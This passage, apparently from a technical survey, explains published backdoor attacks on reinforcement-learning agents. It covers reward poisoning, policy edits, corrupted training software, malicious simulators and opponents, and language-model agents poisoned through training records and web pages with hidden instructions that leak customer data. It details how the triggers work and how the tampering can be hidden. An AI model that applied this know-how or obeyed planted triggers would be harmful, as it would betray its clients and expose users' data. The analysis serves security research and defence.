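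$$\text{swerve: } 1 + 0 = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{stay in lane: } -1 + 9 = 8$$

The agent does better by accepting the penalty and staying on the road, and the attack fails.

A larger fixed reward would work here, since anything above 4.5 makes swerving the better choice. But the attacker has to know how large to make it, and the required reward grows quickly as later rewards matter more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rest of the drive is worth 99, so the attacker needs a reward of almost 50.

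Large fixed rewards can also worsen the agent's ordinary behaviour. An agent that collects a bonus every time the trigger appears can learn to prolong its episodes, because longer episodes contain more triggers. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues give an example in which the agent takes a slow route to its destination for this reason, but only when the discount factor is greater than $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the poisoning rate. If the attacker poisons 0.5% of steps, the discount factor would have to be above 0.995.

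The car-racing experiment shows more plainly how hard it is to make a backdoor reliable without harming the agent's normal performance. A version of TrojDRL with a fixed reward of 10 usually succeeded but ruined the agent's ordinary driving. With a fixed reward of 5, the agent kept 96% of the benign return, but the attack succeeded in only 18% of triggered cases.

### Adjusting the reward to what follows

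SleeperNets avoids the need to guess the right size. The attacker waits until a run is over, picks some of its steps at random and adds the trigger to their observations. Because it has the complete record, it can add up the discounted rewards that followed each step and so estimate the value of the next state, $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$. It then replaces the reward with

$$r'_t = \pm c - \alpha\gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

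The sign is plus if the agent took the target action and minus otherwise. The number $\alpha$ controls how much of the future the attacker cancels out, and $\alpha = 1$ cancels all of it.

With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the driving agent still gets 1 for swerving, since nothing follows a swerve. For staying in its lane it now gets $-1 - 9 = -10$. The choices become

$$\text{swerve: } 1 + 0 = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{stay in lane: } -10 + 9 = -1$$

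Swerving is now better by 2, no matter how long or valuable the rest of the drive is, because the adjustment removes the rest of the drive from the comparison.

The change lowers the value of passing the sticker from 10 to 1, so the agent might learn to avoid roads where the sticker could appear. To prevent this, the attacker adds the lost value, discounted by one step, to the reward for the step just before. This adds $0.9 \times (10 - 1) = 8.1$ and raises that reward from 1 to 9.1, so driving towards the sticker looks as good to the agent as it did in honest training.

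Rathbun and colleagues prove that with both adjustments, the best policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is the best policy for the client's own task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true value of each state and that the triggered states never occur in the client's task. It also applies only to the best possible policy, which real training approximates.

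The experiments support the idea behind the proof. In car racing, when the attacker ignored the future ($\alpha = 0$), the attack succeeded in about 23% of triggered cases at both reward sizes. With the full adjustment, it succeeded in 97% to 100%. In Breakout, the attack succeeded every time with or without the adjustment.

The full comparison covered two Atari games, car racing, highway merging, a small robotic car and Bitcoin trading. In all six, SleeperNets succeeded in 100% of triggered cases, averaged over three training runs, and kept at least 96.5% of the benign return. TrojDRL, which uses fixed rewards, had success rates above 97% in the two Atari games and in trading, but only 87% with the robotic car and 57% in highway merging. With SleeperNets, the attackers stopped poisoning whenever the agent was already responding to the trigger every time, which reduced the share of altered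 steps to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in trading.

The trading result is less alarming than it looks from the numbers. The agent learned to bet everything on a fall in Bitcoin's price, but the trigger was an extra yes-or-no input that the researchers had added to its observations, and a real client would probably ask what that input was for. The agent could also reverse its position the next day.

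### Attacks that keep rewards within normal limits

Rewards in the driving example normally lie between 0 and 1, so the adjusted rewards of 9.1 and −10 are easy to spot. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards also lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple check that flags any reward outside the normal range would catch both attacks without raising a false alarm. Many training programs also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. This can stop the attack even if nobody checks for it. If the program clips rewards to between 0 and 1, swerving is worth 1 and staying in lane is worth $0 + 9 = 9$, so the agent stays in lane.

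The "inception" attack, called Q-Incept, gets around these limits by also changing the recorded actions. In the driving example, the attacker finds a step in which the car stayed in its lane and kept going, adds the sticker to the observation, and changes the recorded action to "swerve". The record now shows a car that swerved at the sticker, earned 1 and drove on safely, for a total of $1 + 9 = 10$. In other altered steps, the car stays in its lane at the sticker and earns 0, for a total of 9. Every reward is within the normal range, and the agent learns to swerve because the records show that swerving has good consequences. The car never swerves during these steps, so the training run contains no unusual accidents.

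In practice, the attacker has to work out which steps had good outcomes, so Q-Incept trains a second network on the agent's unaltered experience to estimate how good each action was. It concentrates on the steps with the best and worst results. When an action turned out well, the attack relabels it as the target action. When an action other than the target turned out badly, the attack adds the trigger and leaves the action unchanged, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger is a mistake. It then sets the rewards to the highest or lowest value seen so far.

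Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks in seven tasks, keeping the rewards in each attack within the normal range. The table gives the share of triggered cases in which the agent took the target action, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Poisoning rate | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Robotic car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
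| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Computer network defence | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

SleeperNets succeeded in every triggered case of highway merging when its rewards were unbounded, but almost never when they had to stay within limits. Clipping rewards is therefore an obstacle to that attack, but not to attackers in general. Q-Incept gets around clipping by changing the actions, and when the researchers removed that step, its success rate in network defence fell below 5%.

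Q-Incept is also less reliable in some settings. In Pacman its success rate fell to 60% when the poisoning rate dropped from 0.3% to 0.1%, and in network defence it fell to 31% when the rate dropped from 1% to 0.5%. In highway merging it failed in more than a third of triggered cases even when the attacker altered one step in ten. Rathbun and colleagues suggest several reasons for the highway result. All the rewards in that task are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task very quickly, and a crash ends the run at once, so an agent can lose a lot of reward by taking the target action. They think the design of a training task might therefore offer some protection. In Breakout, by contrast, a player can often stand still for several frames without harm, so an agent loses little by learning to do so. Success in Breakout is therefore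 weak evidence that an attack would work elsewhere.

The limits constrain some attackers more than others. An intruder may have to get past an honest trainer's clipping and checks. A malicious trainer can switch off the clipping, and needs to keep the rewards plausible only if the client will see them. Relabelling actions also leaves records in which the action does not lead to the recorded next state, and someone with access to the simulator could check for this. An outsider who supplies only a simulator or a practice opponent can't rewrite the records, and has to influence the agent through what actually happens in the environment.

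### Editing a finished policy

An attacker who can change the finished network can plant a backdoor without taking part in training. InfrectroRL, the first of two attacks by Vyas and colleagues, needs only the parameter file and no training data. It takes minutes on a graphics processor, whereas a training-time attack may take hours or days. A malicious trainer could use it after an honest run, and so could an intruder who intercepts the file or uploads an altered copy to a public site under a similar name.

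The attack modifies one neuron in each layer of the network so that together they act as a switch. The first-layer neuron takes input only from the few pixels where the trigger will appear, and it activates only when those pixels are very close to a chosen pattern. The chosen neuron in each later layer strengthens the signal from the one before. At the output, the signal boosts the target action and suppresses all the others.

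The switch stays off when the trigger is absent. Vyas and colleagues prove that the edited policy then earns the same return as the original would without those few neurons. The backdoor therefore lowers the return only by whatever the neurons used to contribute. If they contributed little, a client has almost no chance of noticing the loss in the agent's score.

In 150 test games for each of six Atari titles, the edited agents took the target action in at least 99% of triggered cases. Without the trigger, they matched a clean agent in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, but reached 94% of its performance in Beam Rider, 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Q\*bert. A client with a clean agent for comparison might notice the larger gaps, but few clients have one. The edited agents also resisted two published defences against backdoors.

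The attacker has less freedom in choosing the trigger than this suggests. The attack calculates the most effective pixel values from the network's parameters, and the experiments insert them directly into the image. Producing the same values through a camera, in changing light and at varying distances, would be much harder.

Vyas and colleagues also report that their attacks match or beat TrojDRL, but that comparison is shaky. In their tests, TrojDRL succeeded in 27% of triggered cases in Breakout and 33% in Q\*bert. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, a version of TrojDRL had success rates of 99.8% and 98.4% in the same two games. The training set-ups differed, so both results may be correct, but the gap shows how much an attack's success depends on settings such as the size of the reward. InfrectroRL's near-perfect success rate doesn't depend on this comparison.

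### A backdoor in the training software

The second attack by Vyas and colleagues, TrojanentRL, is built into the rollout buffer, the software that stores an agent's observations, actions and rewards until the learning algorithm uses them. Trainers usually download the buffer as part of a larger library and seldom read its code. The malicious version works like the normal one until it detects a white patch in the corner of an image. It then changes the stored observations and rewards so that the agent learns the backdoor. The trainer may be honest and run the agreed algorithm on the agreed task.

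In the abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Vyas and colleagues say that this backdoor "survives full model retraining". This is true only while the corrupted buffer remains in use. Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters and the backdoor with them, but the buffer then plants a new one. The same happens if the trainer changes the network's design. If the trainer starts again with a clean copy of the buffer, nothing in the method would bring the backdoor back. Because the corrupted software plants the backdoor again in each run, a client who suspects one can't get rid of it by asking the same trainer to retrain with the same code.

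TrojanentRL was less reliable than the direct edit. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of triggered cases in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but in only 30% in Breakout, 31% in Q\*bert and 23% in Space Invaders. The agent's score in Space Invaders still fell by 78% when the trigger appeared, which suggests that the training had disturbed its behaviour even where it did not produce the intended action.

Attackers have corrupted widely used software components before. Vyas and colleagues point to torchtriton, a malicious package that exploited the way an installer chooses between packages with the same name, and to hidden code discovered in 2024 that could let an attacker run commands on other people's machines. Neither case involved a backdoor in a trained agent, but both show that malicious code can reach a trainer through ordinary updates, which is the part of the attack that a laboratory experiment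 cannot test.

### Ordinary training choices that affect a backdoor

Most of these experiments use plain versions of the learning algorithms. In practice, trainers often add techniques to preserve an agent's ability to learn, known as plasticity, which neural networks tend to lose over a long training run. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, tested whether these techniques help or hinder an attacker. They combined seven common techniques with four attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on nine control tasks such as balancing a pole and moving a simulated robot. Including later tests of several techniques at once, they covered 14,664 cases.

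When the attacker planted the backdoor while the agent was learning from scratch, the techniques had little effect on the backdoor's success rate. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, reduced it the most, by about 9%. The effects were stronger when the attacker added the backdoor by further training an already trained agent. In that case, weight clipping, which caps the size of the network's parameters, reduced the success rate by an average of 17%. Ma and colleagues found that a backdoor tends to rely on a small number of unusually large parameters, so a cap damages it.

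Weight clipping is still a poor defence because it also lowered the agent's performance on its intended task by an average of 20%. Most of the other techniques weakened both the backdoor and the agent to some degree.

The exception was sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which looks for parameter values that still work well when changed slightly. In the robot tasks it raised the success rate of backdoors added after training from 17.8% to 32.6%, and performance on the proper task from 0.745 to 0.814 on the study's scale. Ma and colleagues argue that a backdoor is fragile because the agent has to learn it from a few altered steps with large rewards, and the rest of the training keeps disturbing it. They say SAM strengthens the updates that build the backdoor and moves it to parameter values where later changes do less damage.

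Ma and colleagues also tested combinations of techniques. Combining those that weaken a backdoor gave no extra protection, and adding SAM to them made the backdoor even stronger. The most effective combination raised the backdoor's success rate in the robot tasks to 41.8% and performance on the proper task to 0.915. They argue that the other techniques clear space in a trained network and spread the backdoor over more of it, and that SAM then makes the result stable.

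Even the strongest of these backdoors failed in most triggered cases. Adding a backdoor to a trained robot controller through further training therefore seems much harder than the near-perfect Atari results suggest, although the tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. The study also gives clients a reason to be cautious about higher scores. A trainer could choose SAM simply because it produces a better agent, but that agent would also be easier for an attacker to alter later.

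## Backdoors planted through a simulator or a training partner

A cautious client might write its own reward function, run the update step on its own machines, and get only a simulator or a practice opponent from outside. An attacker then cannot change the rewards, which rules out TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept. Two attacks presented at machine-learning conferences in 2026 show that the agent can still learn a backdoor. Daze works through the simulator, and SCAB ("supply-chain backdoor") works through an opponent or teammate.

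Both exploit the fact that a reward function only attaches numbers to events. A learning algorithm judges an action by its immediate reward and by what it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The client calculates the reward $r$, but the simulator produces $s'$, and an opponent's moves also affect it. An outsider who controls the simulator or the opponent can therefore raise or lower the value of an action while every reward remains correct.

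### A simulator that takes away control

Daze is the attack that Rathbun and colleagues used on the laboratory robot in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. Many robot simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive an action and return the next state, and the client's code calculates the reward. The simulator's author never sees that reward and may not know the task, since one client might be training a walking robot and another a mechanical arm. The attacker therefore needs a punishment that works across tasks, and Daze uses random movement, which is bad for almost any task.

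The simulator works normally in most steps. In a small share of them, it adds the trigger to the observation it returns and checks whether the agent responds with the target action. If the agent does not, the simulator discards its commands and moves the robot at random for several steps, during which Rathbun and colleagues call the agent "dazed". The simulator also alters the observations in these steps, for instance by adding noise, so the agent can learn to recognise that it has lost control.

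If the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It removes the trigger, shows the agent the same state and lets it choose again. The agent learns that when the trigger is present, the target action is harmless and any other action reduces its reward. A real robot, however, does carry out the target action.

The driving agent from the earlier example earns 1 for every step on the road. With a discount factor of 0.9, a safe drive is worth 10. Suppose the agent can steer left, go straight or steer right. Steering either way takes the car off the road, which earns nothing and ends the drive. The attacker wants the agent to steer left when it sees a sticker. This trigger is rare enough that its later appearances can be ignored.

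If the agent steers left at the sticker, the simulator removes the sticker and lets it choose again. It goes straight, and the drive is still worth 10, or 9 if the client's program counts the pause as a step that earned nothing. If the agent sensibly goes straight at the sticker, the simulator takes over for two random steps. The car has a one-in-three chance of surviving each. Working backwards from the second random step,

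$$\text{one random step left: } \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.9 \times 10) = 3.33$$

$$\text{two random steps left: } \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.9 \times 3.33) = 1.33$$

Steering left is worth at least 9 and going straight is worth 1.33, so the agent learns to steer left. The client's own formula calculated every reward correctly for what the simulated car did.

A better reward function would not prevent this. In the laboratory task, the robot lost 100 points for a collision and 5 points for every step too close to the other robot. It still learned to accelerate at the trigger, because accelerating there never caused a collision in the simulator. A heavier penalty for collisions could even help the attacker, because a period of random driving would then lose the robot more points.

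### What the proofs guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about Daze. The first is that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state. The second is that any such policy is also optimal in the client's own task when the trigger is absent. The second follows largely from the first, because a policy that always takes the target action in triggered states is never dazed, so for that policy the altered simulator behaves like an unaltered one.

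The proofs assume that acting at random is never part of the best way to do the task. Formally, Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if in every state it does better than a uniformly random choice of action would:

$$V^{M}_{\pi}(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q^{M}_{\pi}(s,a')\right]$$

Rathbun and colleagues assume that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better. This holds for most tasks anyone would want to train a robot for, but it can fail in particular states. For example, a robot choosing between two equally short routes loses nothing by picking at random. They argue that Daze should still work in such a task as long as the agent might later reach a state where acting at random hurts its performance. Making the agent move at random for several steps makes it more likely to reach such a state.

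As with SleeperNets, the guarantee covers only the best possible policy. In the experiments, the attack's success depended heavily on the length of the punishment. In tasks with continuous controls, the simulator makes the punishment proportional to how far the agent's action was from the target. With the setting used in the main experiments, an action that missed by 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 led to four random steps. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this setting gave a success rate of 92%. Dividing the punishment by eight reduced the rate to 40%, and doubling it raised the rate to 96%. Showing the trigger more often did not raise the success rate. The attack succeeded in 87% of triggered cases when the trigger appeared in 0.25% of steps, and in 86% when it appeared in 2%.

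### Results in simulation

The main tests used three standard MuJoCo tasks and two tasks that Rathbun and colleagues built to match their physical robots. In "Intersection", a wheeled robot must wait for another robot to cross before going, and in "Waiter", a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The figures were measured in simulation and averaged over five training runs.

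| Task | Attack success | Benign return | Clean agent's return | Further steps spent dazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.2% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 | 1.7% |

Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in benign return on the MuJoCo tasks, but the backdoored agents averaged 6% less than the clean agent on Half Cheetah. Returns from separate training runs differed by nearly as much, and the backdoored agents did slightly better in the other two tasks. A client couldn't conclude anything from gaps of this size. The gap in Waiter was 11%, though those results also varied widely.

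The poisoning rate understates the tampering, as the last column shows. In Intersection, the simulator showed the trigger in 1% of steps and took control away from the agent in another 2.3%, or about 46,000 of the two million steps. The share of dazed steps generally falls during training, because an agent that has learned to obey the trigger is no longer punished.

The trigger in the three MuJoCo tasks was an extra number appended to the agent's observation. The target action set every motor control to −1, which made the simulated robots fall over or stop. This setup fairly tests whether the agent can learn to associate the trigger with the action, but an attacker could not create such a trigger by placing something in front of a deployed robot.

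Daze did much better on these three tasks than TrojDRL and SleeperNets, neither of which succeeded in more than 66% of triggered cases. But those methods were designed for a fixed list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to write their own versions for continuous controls. The Atari games give a fairer comparison. With the trigger in 0.3% of steps, Daze succeeded in 99.3% of triggered cases in Q\*bert, 99.9% in Frogger, 99.4% in Pacman and 97.6% in Breakout. Q-Incept and SleeperNets succeeded in between 99.2% and 100%, but they could read and change the agent's rewards. Daze agents' ordinary scores were also close to or better than those of clean agents. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that occasional random movement may make an agent more robust, as some deliberate training techniques do.

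Clipping rewards offers no protection against Daze, which leaves them alone.

The attack also works with algorithms other than PPO. With TD3, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, the attack succeeded in at least 99.5% of triggered cases on all three MuJoCo tasks. The clean Hopper score reported for TD3 matches PPO's to the decimal, so it is probably not a reliable baseline. With DQN, an older algorithm, the attack's success rate in Breakout was 74% when the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps and 90% when it appeared in 1%.

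### Tests on physical robots

A behaviour learned in simulation may not carry over to a real robot, whose sensors are noisier and whose surroundings never quite match the simulation. Rathbun and colleagues tested their agents on two Turtlebot2 robots at a mock intersection and on a Fetch robot carrying a ball. The robots used depth cameras, which measure distance instead of colour. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. Its position and size had varied slightly in the simulator so that the agents would recognise it from different places.

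When the foam trigger was in view, the Turtlebot drove forward almost without turning and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot turned sharply left, ran into a wall and dropped the ball. Without the foam, both completed their tasks. The evidence is videos and recorded speeds from runs with and without the foam, which show that the backdoor can work on real robots but not how often. The success rates above 90% come from simulation. The rooms were also favourable to the attack, since flat walls kept background objects out of the cameras' view and the simulated rooms closely copied the real ones.

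Huang, Ye and colleagues did measure success on a physical robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (January 2026), which appeared a month before the Daze study. They used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers with both a colour camera and a laser scanner. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor where the camera will see it, but the laser readings still depend on where the robot is. The agent may therefore fail to respond to a patch it saw in training, because the rest of its observation is different.

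The robot trained on many variations of the patch. An image generator produced a new one each time, and the training program varied its size and brightness and sometimes covered part of it. The attacker then printed one example. The robot did what the attacker wanted in 83.5% of trials with the patch, and reached its goal in 89.1% of trials without it, compared with 91.1% for a robot without the backdoor. Training on a single fixed patch instead reduced the attack's success rate to 43.4%. With TRPO, a different learning algorithm, the full method succeeded in 76.3% of trials.

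These are better measurements of physical success than the Daze study provides, although the description of the tests does not give the number of trials behind the percentages. The attack needs more access than Daze. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add visual triggers to about 5% of the training data and cannot change the reward function. But their published algorithm includes a separate update that trains the policy directly towards the target action whenever the patch is present, which somebody who supplied only a simulator could not perform. The method therefore suits a malicious trainer, while Daze would also work for an outsider whose client runs the training.

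Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, used triggers that would blend into a workplace, unlike those in the other two studies. The triggers were common workshop objects lying at the edge of the camera's view. Two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6, sorted screws and packed parts. With the object present, the arms dropped a screw or a roll of solder in 8 to 10 of the 10 attempts at each task, which is a small sample. The arms had learned by copying recorded human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, and the attacker had altered five of the recordings, a tenth of the total. But the study shows how ordinary a physical trigger can be, and it points to a constraint that simulations often leave out. Industrial arms reject movements that exceed their limits on speed or force. Dropping a part breaks none of those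 limits, so a conventional safety monitor would let it happen.

### An opponent that rewards obedience

The developer of a simulator controls everything that happens in it, but the supplier of an opponent controls only that opponent's moves. Whether those moves are enough to steer the learning agent depends on the game. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Another player chooses A or B. The agent earns 1 for choosing the same letter, 0 for choosing the other one, and a fixed amount $r$ between 0 and 1 for sitting out. By default, the other player always chooses A, so the agent learns to choose A too.

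An attacker who controls the other player wants the agent to sit out. The attacker's best plan is to choose A and B equally often, which makes either letter worth 0.5 to the agent. The agent will then sit out if $r$ is 0.6. If $r$ is 0.4, no plan will work, because one of the letters will always be worth at least 0.5. An attacker who could change the rewards would instead raise $r$ above 1.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible in a given task is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Such attacks may still be common and easy to find in particular games, but the attacker has no general guarantee of success, unlike in the theory of Daze. Mohammadi and colleagues also study an attacker who wants to change the agent's whole policy without using a trigger.

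SCAB, by Liu and colleagues, adds a trigger that the opponent performs. If the agent responds with the target behaviour, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away enough points, then goes back to playing to win. If the agent does anything else, the opponent returns to normal play at once. In the main tests, the trigger is doing nothing for four steps in a row, and in the main Pong test the target behaviour is the same.

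The opponent needs two skills for this, and its maker trains both before the client downloads it. It must recognise the agent's moves, which it does using a small network that identifies them from recent frames of the game with more than 99.5% accuracy. It must also lose quickly from any position, even to a player who is trying not to win. The opponent learned to dodge the ball in Pong, put its head in the way of the agent's fist in Boxing, and steer into the nearest wall in Surround, where players try to avoid walls and trails.

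In the abstract on the conference's website, Liu and colleagues report that corrupting 3% of the training data gave a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return. The full results are much more uneven. The table covers agents trained with PPO, and its last two columns are for those with memory.

| Game | Success, agent without memory | Success, agent with memory | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger in 30% of steps |
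|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Only the combination of Boxing and an agent with memory passed 90%. Memory probably helps because the reward for obeying arrives some time later, as the opponent gradually loses on purpose. The type of game matters because an agent can play Pong well while paying little attention to its opponent, but in Boxing it has to watch the opponent constantly.

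The falls in return of 80% or more depend on the opponent standing still for almost a third of the game, at moments chosen by another trained network. When the trigger took up 10% of steps, the Boxing agent lost only 18% of its return, though the Surround agent lost half. Agents without memory lost between 35% and 44% even at the highest trigger rate. BACKDOORL, whose attacker builds the victim's policy directly, reached 93.6% in the same Boxing test, so controlling the whole training process gained an attacker very little in that game.

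In the published algorithm, the 3% figure is the probability that the opponent starts the trigger at any ordinary step, which means about one trigger every 33 steps of normal play. Since each trigger lasts four steps, the idle moves would take up nearly a tenth of the game, not counting the deliberate losing.

Liu and colleagues also tried SCAB in other settings. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the success rate was 42% when one of the opponents was malicious, and about the same when the agent's teammate was. A teammate can't reward the agent by losing, so it plays badly whenever the agent fails to obey, an approach similar to Daze's. In a continuous task called Simple Push, the success rate was 78%, but the agent's return without the trigger fell from −24 to −43, so a client would have good reason to reject it.

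### Getting the trigger to the agent

SCAB's trigger is the easiest of these to deliver, because anyone who plays against the agent can stand still. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the agent's sensors or even be the person who supplied the opponent. This makes the attack plausible in trading, online games and other settings where strangers routinely interact with the agent. But an innocent opponent might also pause for four steps and set off the backdoor, which could lead the client to investigate. More distinctive triggers were harder to teach. In Pong, three upward moves in a row worked in 65% of cases, while up, up, down worked in less than 15%.

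To activate a Daze backdoor, someone has to place an object where the robot's camera will see it, which is easy on a public street but harder in a locked warehouse. The attacker also has to choose the trigger before knowing who will use the simulator. A foam cross that shows up on a depth camera won't work on a robot that navigates only by laser scanner, and an extra number in the observation won't work on any physical robot.

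The target action raises a similar problem. Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as universal because it needs no knowledge of the client's rewards. The method of punishment does seem universal, but they chose each target action to cause failure in the task at hand. Accelerating, for example, is dangerous at a crossing but may be harmless in an empty corridor. A malicious developer of a general-purpose simulator would have to pick an action harmful to most of its users, or build the simulator for one kind of robot. A firm that writes a custom simulator for a single client would already know the robot, the cameras and the task, so it is probably the more worrying supplier.

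### Hiding the tampering from the client

A malicious simulator that sometimes adds odd shapes to the camera image and ignores the agent's commands can be hard to catch, because honest simulators do similar things on purpose. Engineers use domain randomisation, which varies the lighting, textures, sensor noise and agent's actions during training, so that the agent can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Rathbun and colleagues found that bright objects made their real depth camera return blank patches. A simulator that imitated this fault would produce images about as strange as those containing the trigger. Large projects also run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, too many for anyone to watch.

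The disguise is imperfect because Daze disturbs the agent only when it has ignored the trigger, whereas legitimate randomisation disturbs it whatever it has just done. A client who knew what to look for could search the rollouts for random movement that depends on the agent's previous action. The client could also look for steps in which the agent gave a command and nothing moved, since the simulator freezes for a step each time the agent obeys the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues expect that finding such patterns without many false alarms will be difficult, and leave it to future research.

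Reading the simulator's code is more promising. However the attacker disguises the backdoor, the code has to compare the agent's action with a target and take control away from the agent when they differ. A legitimate simulator has little need for such code. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend simulators that are open-source or built in-house, but warn that inspection can miss things.

SCAB leaves even less to find in the client's own systems. Liu and colleagues say that the usual training statistics look normal, but their results only partly support this. With the trigger probability at 3%, the Pong agent without memory scored 15.3 against a clean opponent, compared with 18.9 for an honestly trained agent. In Surround, even a 1% probability made training games about 48% longer. A client who had trained a similar agent before might notice either change.

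The supplied opponent is easier to examine. It has to keep track of its own score and switch between modes, which, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, goes slightly beyond what an ordinary neural network can do. They therefore had to package it with extra program code, and a client who read that code would find the switch. Attackers may eventually be able to hide the switch inside a single network, as in *BACKDOORL*, in which case the client would receive only a file of parameters.

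## Language-model agents trained with outside data, environments or computers

A robot or game-playing agent usually starts training with no skills. A language model can already write programs, fill in forms and use a web browser before reinforcement learning begins. It could also upload a file of passwords or write code with a security hole, although its earlier training has usually made this unlikely. An attacker therefore only needs to teach the model when to use a harmful skill it already has.

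The terms used for robots also apply to language models. The state is the text so far, including the user's instructions, the model's own output and anything its tools have returned. Each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and some tokens form commands that a tool carries out. A rollout is one complete answer or, for an agent, one complete session. Any text that reaches the model, such as a comment in a program or a hidden line on a web page, can serve as a trigger, which makes triggers much easier to deliver than a physical object like a foam cross hung beside a road.

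The reward can come from people, from another language model acting as a grader or from an automatic check. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains, often with PPO, to get high scores from the reward model. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Rewards from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, are called verifiable rewards.

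Developers often begin training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded answers token by token, much as the game-playing agent in *BACKDOORL* learned to copy recorded moves. This is not reinforcement learning. Most published backdoors in language-model agents come from this stage, so their success rates don't show what an attacker could do through rewards alone.

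### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many of the experiments with verifiable rewards use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a variant of PPO. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well the policy usually does. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

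where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question.

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and the others have $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. If all four answers had been right, each reward would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

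The advantage is a single number for the whole answer. If the first answer had also contained an irrelevant or harmful sentence, the update would have reinforced that sentence along with the arithmetic, because the checker checked only the final number. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attribute GRPO's weakness to this use of one advantage for the whole answer. They add that rewarding individual steps doesn't solve the problem, because step rewards don't assess every word either.

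### Poisoned records, starting models and websites

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of how outsiders can compromise such agents, though it relies mainly on supervised fine-tuning. It tested three entry points on two sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to help customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on copies of websites. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information, such as a customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server when a trigger appeared.

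| Entry point | Attack success, τ-Bench | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training records | 97% with 100 records (2.5%) | 99% with 454 records (1%) |
| Backdoored starting model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 100% with 200 records (5%) | 92% with 1,242 records (2.3%) |

At the first entry point, the attacker poses as a data vendor and slips altered sessions into the training records. The attack's success rate rose steeply with the number of altered records, from 1% with 80 to 97% with 100 in τ-Bench. The agents did their proper tasks as well as agents trained on clean records, so a client would have seen only the expected improvement.

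The second attacker publishes a starting model that already contains the backdoor, and the client fine-tunes it on clean data. In WebArena, the client used the original training records with the malicious ones removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. But the attacker had trained the backdoor in strongly, with poisoned examples making up half of the attacker's training data for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena, far more than in the other two attacks.

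The third method is new to language-model agents and needs no access to the client's data or model. Many developers have a strong "teacher" model explore websites or use tools, then train a cheaper model on the records. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher follows them, and the cheaper model learns to do the same. In WebArena, other language models filtered the records before training, but enough malicious ones still got through for the attack to work.

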